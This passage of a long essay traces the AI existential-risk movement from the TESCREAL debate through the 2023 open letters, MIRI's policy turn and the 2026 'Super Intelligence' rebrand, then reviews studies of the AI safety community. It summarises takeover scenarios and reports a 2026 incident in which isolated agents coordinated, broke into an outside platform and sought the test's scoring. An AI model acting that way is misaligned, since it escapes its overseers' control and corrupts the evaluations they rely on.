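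Ozy Brennan wrote the fullest reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, and conceded that the label is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. An outsider would still notice that both expect AI to transform the world soon, just as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believed in elections. But people can accept the same premises without sharing a creed. Brennan pointed out that many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Members of these movements use the phrase "getting off the crazy train" for the point at which each of them refuses to follow an argument further.

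Brennan also thought that the underlying disagreement was about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who accepted that estimate and saw no larger threat would want much more drastic action on climate than most governments do. Longtermists give AI priority because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. If their estimate of that risk is wrong, studying the history of eugenics will not correct it.

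Hughes also objected to the label. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and were still defending their position in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* They agreed that these philosophies had flaws, but thought the label presented a varied set of ideas as a plot by rich men in Silicon Valley.

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, came closer to alleging a plan. Her working paper *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) called effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". By the late 1990s the Extropians' politics embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. In 2002 Hughes, the sociologist who later warned about millennial biases, advised them to emphasise safety, fairness and government regulation. Gleiberman argues that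 transhumanists then presented their old aims as humanitarian work. For example, the Singularity Institute told potential donors in 2002 that the singularity was the most effective way it knew to do good with a given sum of money. Other transhumanists warned of existential risks from the technologies they hoped to see. In her view, admitting the dangers in advance protected the project from critics, and talk of catastrophe brought it influence over research and policy.

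Her best evidence is Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom estimated that colonising the surrounding group of galaxies one second earlier would result in more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded, however, that utilitarians should care far more about existential risk than about speed, because a catastrophe would lose all future lives instead of one second's worth. Safety and expansion into space are parts of one argument here, but Bostrom published all of it under his own name, so it was not hidden, as the term "Trojan horse" implies.

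Gleiberman also notes that the movement replaced the term "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" or "AGI" to escape its fringe reputation. MIRI's explanation of its new name partly supports this. The rest of her account is harder to confirm. Hughes was one transhumanist, and his advice does not show that the founders of effective altruism followed it. Their first large cause was global poverty. A wish to promote superintelligence more respectably also does not explain why Yudkowsky gave up his own project and eventually called for a halt to the research.

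### What resemblance and ancestry can show

Geraci also concluded in *Engineering Prophecies* that the links between robotic and religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of what the technologists predict. Whether they do depends on how often true predictions have the same links. MIRI's rule was that a useful argument works better against false claims than against true ones. Mocking a clown who says that two and two make five fails this test, because the mockery would work equally well if he said four.

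A forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy is likely to justify only a modest drop in confidence, because any accurate forecast of an enormous change would probably sound somewhat like a prophecy. Suppose someone gives a sweeping forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true, and thinks that 90 per cent of false forecasts of this kind resemble prophecy, compared with 60 per cent of true ones. Noticing the resemblance should lower her estimate to about 14 per cent. If true forecasts resemble prophecy as often as false ones, her estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

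The history of failed predictions is a separate reason for doubt. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council discusses AI "doomers" alongside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for an apocalypse. The list is good evidence that people readily believe such predictions on poor grounds. It is less useful for estimating how likely an apocalypse is, because one that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

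The origins of a belief matter most when people have no other reason to hold it. If someone accepts a date for the end of the world only because a preacher announced it, discrediting the preacher removes the only support for the date. If there is also an argument for the belief, a critic still has to find the mistake in it. Otherwise, critics could dismiss almost any position because of its origins, including their own. One reply to Gebru and Torres, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces their own complaints about millenarianism to twentieth-century theology. Hughes traced transhumanism to religious millennialism in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* and remained a transhumanist. Transhumanism's eugenic origins are a good reason to examine what transhumanists mean by a better human being, but they have no bearing on whether a machine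 can design a more capable one.

Cegłowski himself described an idea with mystical origins that came true. Alchemists wanted to turn base metals into gold, and physicists can now do it. But the alchemists were wrong about almost everything that would follow. The gold is radioactive, and the same knowledge turned out to matter far more for building bombs.

A resemblance to religion can suggest which parts of the story to check first. Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity has no obvious counterpart in scripture. The religious elements are mostly those the god scenario adds to Good's argument, such as the single ruler and the final choice between salvation and extinction. Someone who grew up with stories of judgement day might easily overlook that these additions need their own support.

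## Warning the public, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong, for readers who already knew the story. It contains nearly all of the god scenario. He expected one of the first very capable AIs to be able to overpower humanity, perhaps by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that would unknowingly make the parts for microscopic machines. Researchers would therefore have to get alignment right on the first attempt that mattered. He asked governments for nothing, because he thought people could not simply decide not to build such AI while chips were everywhere and methods kept improving. He still hoped that careful people would build it first and use it to stop everyone else. He said he would settle for an AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

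Christiano replied on the forum that the risk was serious, but that even with only one try at controlling such an AI, people could first learn from weaker ones.

### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In an open letter later that month, FLI, the non-profit behind the Puerto Rico conference, asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to force them to stop if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

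FLI wrote for people who had never heard of an intelligence explosion. FLI asked in its letter whether society should allow propaganda, the loss of jobs, machines that might outsmart and replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. This breadth made the letter easy to sign but left people unsure what the six-month pause was for. No laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

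Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Writing in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. Nine months earlier he had called such a decision impossible. He now told a mass audience that he expected "every single member of the human species" to die if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. One reader was John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who had known nothing about AI. He now runs a non-profit that warns the public about it, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

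In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement does not mention superintelligence, a mechanism, a date or a policy, so someone who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as easily as Yudkowsky could. It made extinction a respectable subject for ministers to discuss, but did not commit the companies to any action.

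Ian Hogarth, a British investor with money in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, used much stronger language in an essay for the *Financial Times* that April. He called for a slower race to "God-like AI", by which he meant a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. He wrote that an abbreviation like AGI did not convey how enormous the change would be. He wanted governments to move the most dangerous research from competing companies to a secure laboratory. In June the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which had £100 million to spend.

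The taskforce hired researchers to test existing models instead of building that laboratory. The tests checked, for example, whether a model would help someone hack a computer or make a biological weapon. They are worth doing even if nobody ever builds the machine with godlike powers that Hogarth's essay was about.

### MIRI turns to persuasion

In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy, communication and research, in that order. Its main aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders thought that alignment research, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed in time. They also thought that the public's reaction to ChatGPT and to the warnings of 2023 had made an agreement more likely, though still unlikely. Later that year MIRI parted with the team that had carried on its mathematical work.

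MIRI's plan changed in this period, but its story hardly did. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence, in 2013 he wanted to work out how to make one safe, and in 2024 he wanted to persuade governments to forbid building one. All three plans were based on the assumption that the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future, but his view of what a small organisation could do about it changed.

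MIRI set out its new case in a 2025 text called "The Problem". In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) interpret MIRI as arguing that either governments quickly build an international "off switch" for AI development, or humanity loses control and dies. MIRI expected companies, armies or states that controlled the first AI systems powerful enough to escape human control to gain power only briefly before the systems took over.

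Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, made the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list in September 2025. Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that this ending is predictable even if the route to it is not. They proposed a treaty under which inspectors would monitor any cluster of computers more powerful than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. The book still warns of superintelligence, takeover and human extinction, but its argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because companies might reach superintelligence by continuing to train larger systems.

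People who repeat the book's argument may express less certainty than its title does. Talking Points Memo's opinion piece *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the book as arguing that superintelligence "could result in human extinction". Far more people can accept this weaker claim, and it would still justify a great deal of caution.

FLI used the softer version in its next big campaign, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The introduction lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and threats to national security before extinction. The signatories included Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. They would probably not have agreed on a theory of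 takeoff, but they could support the ban without believing that an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence.

### Extinction, jobs or data centres

A campaign that leads with superintelligence has a clear demand but has so far drawn few marchers. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer describes them as mostly men and nearly all white. Soares spoke at the protest. The month before, he and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's office.

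Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks larger protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. In his view, these problems all arise because a few unaccountable investors and executives are gaining too much power. A worker who fears losing their job and a researcher who fears a machine takeover could therefore support the same restraints on AI companies. Sherman also wants to start from people's existing worries, although his own main concern is extinction.

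Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks such an alliance could lose sight of what matters most to safety researchers. A law on children's chatbots or a local ban on data centres might satisfy its supporters without doing anything about a dangerous model. He thinks the field's main advantages are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. McCoy answers that Congress will write laws about AI anyway and will listen to whoever takes part.

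Both men have a point, and the choice depends partly on which policy a campaign wants. An audit of a company's most capable models would serve people worried about hacking as well as those worried about extinction. But complaints about data centres do not justify a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so anyone who wants that ban must eventually persuade people that superintelligence is possible and dangerous.

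Warnings of extinction may also encourage violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about AI and existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without much violence, and suggests that organised politics gives angry people a better way to act. One attack is too little evidence to show that such warnings lead to violence, but it gives campaigners a reason to choose their words carefully. The Center for AI Safety had parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

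### What persuades people

People often agree with a warning when a pollster asks about it alone. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, showed the 22-word statement on extinction to about 2,400 American adults. It estimated that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. In a poll of 2,000 Americans that FLI published with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

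The results are much less encouraging for MIRI when surveys compare extinction with other worries. In a 2025 report by the group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. The same report found that women were over twice as concerned about AI as men, though few women work in AI safety. An NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI less favourably overall than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Many people want limits on AI, but not mainly for the reasons that led researchers to found the field of AI safety.

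In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, which polls cannot show. They ran three online experiments in 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

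The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. Concern about what AI could do immediately also rose, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and by an uncertain 0.12 in the third.

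One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but expected both to have about equally large effects if they happened.

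This is good evidence that worry about extinction does not simply replace worry about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read a few headlines once, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. They could also say they were very worried about every risk, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

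### Did the warnings steer governments?

*Big bang, low bar* reports that existential risk from AI came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The editors of *Nature* had already urged everyone to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was causing harm in the present.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the companies benefit from such talk. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that people who warn of a terrible machine while building it make themselves look indispensable. He says attention then shifts from questions about who profits, or about warehouse workers under constant surveillance, to how to control a mind that doesn't exist. He gives three examples of governments following this lead. President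 Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strictest duties on the largest future models, Hogarth's taskforce concentrated on extreme and hypothetical risks, and even the European Union's AI Act has a part on the systemic risks of general models.

The European example is the weakest, because most of the Act concerns present uses of AI such as hiring and policing. The American order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, as O'Sullivan acknowledges. It did require companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which reflects the idea that danger grows with scale. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any influence the warnings had there was brief.

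Britain fits his argument best. Hogarth warned about God-like AI in April and had a government post by June. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the taskforce's successor, now called the AI Security Institute, more favourably than O'Sullivan does. They say it studies misuse, bias and society's resilience as well as catastrophic risks. But when ministers gave it that name in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, however, considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The article adds that even the usual focus on immediate harms takes too little account of people in the global South.

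Oldenburg and Papyshev make a broader complaint. They compared MIRI's text with a manifesto by Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and with the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. They found that all three treat the future as almost fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy: a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and a shift of power to marginalised communities for DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer regulators to watch what AI systems actually do and adjust the rules as they learn.

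That is sensible advice for harms that regulators can observe and correct. Yudkowsky's case is that the worst harm could not be corrected, so the advice could replace his only if he were wrong about that. Their comparison also uses one text for each camp, and they say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Hogarth's appointment is one route, but it doesn't show that Britain would otherwise have spent the money on present harms.

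*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines step by step the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk increases hype and investment. This counts as distraction only if the increase is real, the talk caused it, and it draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the rush of investment made more people worry about extinction. This explanation fits investment since 2022 fairly well, but it works less well for the first backers of DeepMind and OpenAI, who funded them before ChatGPT existed.

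### The incidents of 2026

By the summer of 2026, loss of control was no longer entirely hypothetical. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

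Researchers had warned for years that capable systems might get around their makers' restrictions, and they could reasonably say that the break-in was what they meant. A regulator who had dismissed the possibility as science fiction would have been unprepared. But the break-in supports only part of the intelligence explosion story, in which a single system redesigns itself to become far more intelligent and gains power over humanity. The break-in involved many agents, and they neither redesigned themselves in this way nor had power over humanity.

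O'Sullivan's readers could also find support in this episode. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An ordinary management failure had helped cause an event that sounded like the beginning of a film about superintelligence. Stricter rules for companies would have helped against both, so the choice between present harms and loss of control looks less sharp than it did in 2023.

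### An accord and a new name

The American government responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems, which is close to what went wrong in July. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and regulate themselves.

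Despite its name, the accord calls for measures that would make sense for any powerful software. It leaves open the possibility of later laws, but has no provision for stopping an intelligence explosion. Campaigners for a ban had got the word into the title of a presidential document, but had not won the ban itself.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". He had tried out the name in a speech at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

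The order did not change what the law covers. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that Super Intelligence has the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition, which includes spam filters, applies until Congress adopts a new one. Existing laws, contracts and grants keep the old term. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt.

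Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the word "superintelligence" to frighten people, or at least to make them careful, but Trump and some chief executives now use it to reassure them. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort to overcome the backlash against AI and data centres. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, now calls data centres "super intelligence factories". Some companies told Lawler that they would use the term with the president and the federal government, while others did not expect it to spread any further. In a YouGov poll the same week as the article, 53 per cent of Americans thought "artificial intelligence" was the better name, and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

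By December, officials were mostly obeying the order, but several agencies were using both terms on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) also quotes people who still use the older meaning of "superintelligence". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could hardly control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Congressman Ted Lieu said Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near that level.

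Like "singularity" before it, "superintelligence" now has too many meanings. In the week of Lieu's remark, Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. The order's official definition is so broad that a ban using it would cover every spam filter in the country. Anyone who drafts such a ban will have to specify the threshold, as FLI did in 2025 when it described AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

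## Studies of the AI safety community, 2023 to 2026

While campaigners took their warnings to the public, a few scholars began to study the community behind the warnings. Shazeda Ahmed, who now works at the University of California, Los Angeles, had repeatedly met its members at AI events as a graduate student in Berkeley, and thought they were close-knit but marginal. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund began to give them large sums, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. She told Hendrix that she had asked her co-authors why their study would still matter if the community dissolved within a year. FTX collapsed in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

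Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton argue in "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024) that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values, claims and methods for deciding what counts as knowledge. The paper appeared in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. They began with the FTX Future Fund, then examined four "core sites", which their summary for Princeton CITP lists as forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

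### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Forums and career advice bring people into the AI safety community. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety research on the community's forums. Ahmed said on Overthink's *Episode 101* that recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and that they read the same few books. They post research on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Ahmed has also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her that they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

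Forecasters turn the story of an intelligence explosion into dates and probabilities. A funder who expects human-level AI in ten years will choose different projects from one who expects it in fifty, so a forecast can redirect money even if nobody repeats the argument behind it. Forecasters at least make claims that could turn out wrong, which many advocates avoid doing. But some effective altruists complain that colleagues put invented numbers into a simple model and present the alarming result as a forecast.

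Research papers give newcomers a list of problems, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did in 2016. In a second study, Ahmed's group asked people who work on alignment what they do each day and how they know whether they are getting closer to their goal, which is hard to judge when the goal is to control a machine that does not exist yet.

Prize competitions pay people to work on a funder's questions. The best-known example is the FTX Future Fund's 2022 contest, in which some prizes were to depend on a panel of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. After FTX's bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the fund would probably never pay and advising entrants to save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. People who think the whole subject is silly are unlikely to enter such a contest, but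 it can still reward dissent. Open Philanthropy gave one of its two first prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its values.

Ahmed also says the community spreads its ideas through foundations, think tanks and polling organisations it has created, which supply journalists and officials with experts and statistics. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she adds that philanthropists pay for fellowships in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She thinks readers may mistake the views of people in AI safety for a consensus. She and her colleagues saw forum users suggest playing down a project's links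 to effective altruism, whereas researchers who take money from a tobacco company normally have to disclose it.

All this helps explain how someone comes to believe the story, but it does not show whether it is true, since climate scientists also share methods, meet at their own conferences and advise governments. A study of institutions also cannot show how many members of the community believe in an intelligence explosion, or how firmly.

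### The gap between safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller measured how rarely safety researchers write papers with people who study AI ethics, a field that deals mainly with present harms such as bias. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classed authors as safety researchers if their papers matched only safety keywords, as ethics researchers if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed otherwise.

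Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-authorships that join two people from the same group. It was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a co-authorship between the groups counts against both groups but only once in the total. If two groups of roughly equal size chose their co-authors at random, only about half of co-authorships would be within a group.

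The gap is real, but the headline figure makes the field look more divided than it is. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed. The three percentages fit together only if the calculation uses two groups, so it seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign them to a side. The study also reports that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration arises because a few people write papers with a great many others, and has nothing to do with safety or ethics.

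The study covers a different population from Ahmed's. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, and it includes technical work on making AI systems reliable by researchers who may have no opinion about superintelligence.

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have more in common than their choice of co-authors suggests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers on ethics with 1,780 on safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with risks that might come from growing capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque systems, irreproducible results, and weak governance.

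The division also depends on what people call safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that many safety researchers would define their field as the effort to reduce harm from AI. That definition would include work on bias, misinformation and privacy, which the same researchers often treat as marginal. How the field is defined influences who reads whose work and whom officials invite as experts.

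### What people in the field believe

People who work on AI risk think it is much larger than other AI researchers do. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 30 per cent. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The questions differed, and worried people may have been more likely to answer Bensinger, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

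In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how it had probably happened. The options included one close to the god scenario, a gradual loss of control, war, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, so even before ChatGPT, the people most worried about AI were divided over the god scenario.

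*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about what the first human-level AI would look like, how things might go wrong and what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Some said the movement had relied too much on theoretical argument and had been too insular. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common these opinions are, but they show that some insiders made the same complaints as critics.

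Some people who don't work on safety share these fears. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who attends Silicon Valley's AI parties and conferences, has documented researchers who think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway, as Qureshi describes.

### Who joins and who rises

Insiders have described a loop that could preserve the story even if nobody tried to protect it. People who can vividly imagine an AI takeover feel that it is urgent, so they are more likely to join the field. Some of them become senior, set research agendas and award grants, often for work that fits their own picture of the danger. Newcomers then learn that picture as common sense. Wulfsohn gives a first-hand account of the first step, describing how the god scenario took hold of him.

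Selection alone could produce a very worried field. Suppose that 100 students out of 1,000 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent and the other 900 put it at 2 per cent. The average is about 7 per cent. If half of the worried students go into AI safety but only one in fifty of the others do, the average among the recruits will be 37 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. That average would be the same whether the worried students were right or wrong, so an outsider should not treat it as a measure of the danger.

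There are two other possible explanations for the high estimates. People may pick up their opinions after they join, as aog suspects in *aog's Shortform*. The post suggests that views on general AI are so closely correlated that they may come more from social networks and popular writing than from independent reasoning. Or people who study AI risk may learn something that others have missed.

Researchers could test whether selection or persuasion explains the gap by asking applicants to AI safety training programmes for their estimates before the programmes start and every year afterwards. They would have to include rejected applicants and people who later left the field. The gap should be present from the first day if selection explains it, and should grow if members persuade one another. Testing the rest of the loop would require comparing people who win grants and promotions with equally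 able people who hold different views and do not win them. No one appears to have published a study like this.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has come closest to testing whether the sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, for eight weeks of reading and debate. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group's estimate had changed much. The sceptics now knew the arguments well, so ignorance could not explain why they still rejected them. The institute thought the two groups differed mainly in their broader view of how quickly the world changes. Such a difference could lead one person to join the field and another to ignore it.

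The conditions that would let the loop work are better documented than the loop itself. Celia Ford describes many of them in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer. Researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, and many are friends or partners. Paul Christiano, for example, is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. Writers can join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, only after earning "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say a job in alignment is not enough.

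Ford also disclosed that Coefficient Giving, which has given over $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024, is Transformer's primary funder. The article is some evidence that the field's largest donor tolerates criticism, but it also shows how hard it is to write about the field, even critically, without that donor's money.

### How far the description still fits

A researcher outside effective altruism objected that the account of the loop described only part of the field. The researcher had mostly heard cautious statements at meetings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body founded to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Colleagues there thought a catastrophe was likely enough to be worth preventing, but not almost certain, and they also worried about inequality, war, pandemics and climate change. The insider who had described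 the loop agreed that it applied to AI safety within effective altruism. Both were reporting impressions, and a survey comparing the two groups would be more useful than either account.

The academic base of AI safety is growing. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, told Ford that people once regarded the field with "the kind of suspicion" they have of religious recruiters. She now calls safety research a "super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

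Several readers of Transformer thought Ford had described the field as it was a few years earlier. One noted that training organisations now look for people well beyond rationalists and effective altruists, and that BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises on LinkedIn. Another pointed to a £15 million British grant programme that attracted twice as many projects worth funding as it could afford, and added that most MATS researchers publish at a major conference.

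If the story has persisted because of who joins the field, recruits who come through a university department or an advertisement should hold more varied views than those who come through LessWrong. But they may have to apply to the same few funders, and might learn to describe their work in terms those funders like.

### Publishing outside peer review

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the ethics papers for their comparison from two specialist conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for safety papers they added to an earlier collection by searching the websites of 35 laboratories and the work of individual researchers. The newest safety research often appears first on forums such as LessWrong and in preprints, which authors post before any formal review.

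Belief in short timelines is one reason some AI safety researchers skip peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects general AI within two years may resent even the time it takes to write a paper. But David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had also heard people say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, or were too busy. Most other AI researchers post preprints too, because their field moves quickly and peer review is slow and often poor.

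A writer for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence defends reasoning ahead of formal science. Just as court rules exclude some good evidence, science can take much longer to reach the truth than a few far-sighted individuals. Svante Arrhenius, for example, estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, long before most scientists accepted that the warming was happening. However, people remember Arrhenius because he was right, and have forgotten most of his contemporaries who were just as confident but wrong. If the danger is close, a strong argument may justify acting before the usual checks are complete. That urgency is also a reason to find critics quickly, and they will be more useful if they don't already share the author's assumptions.

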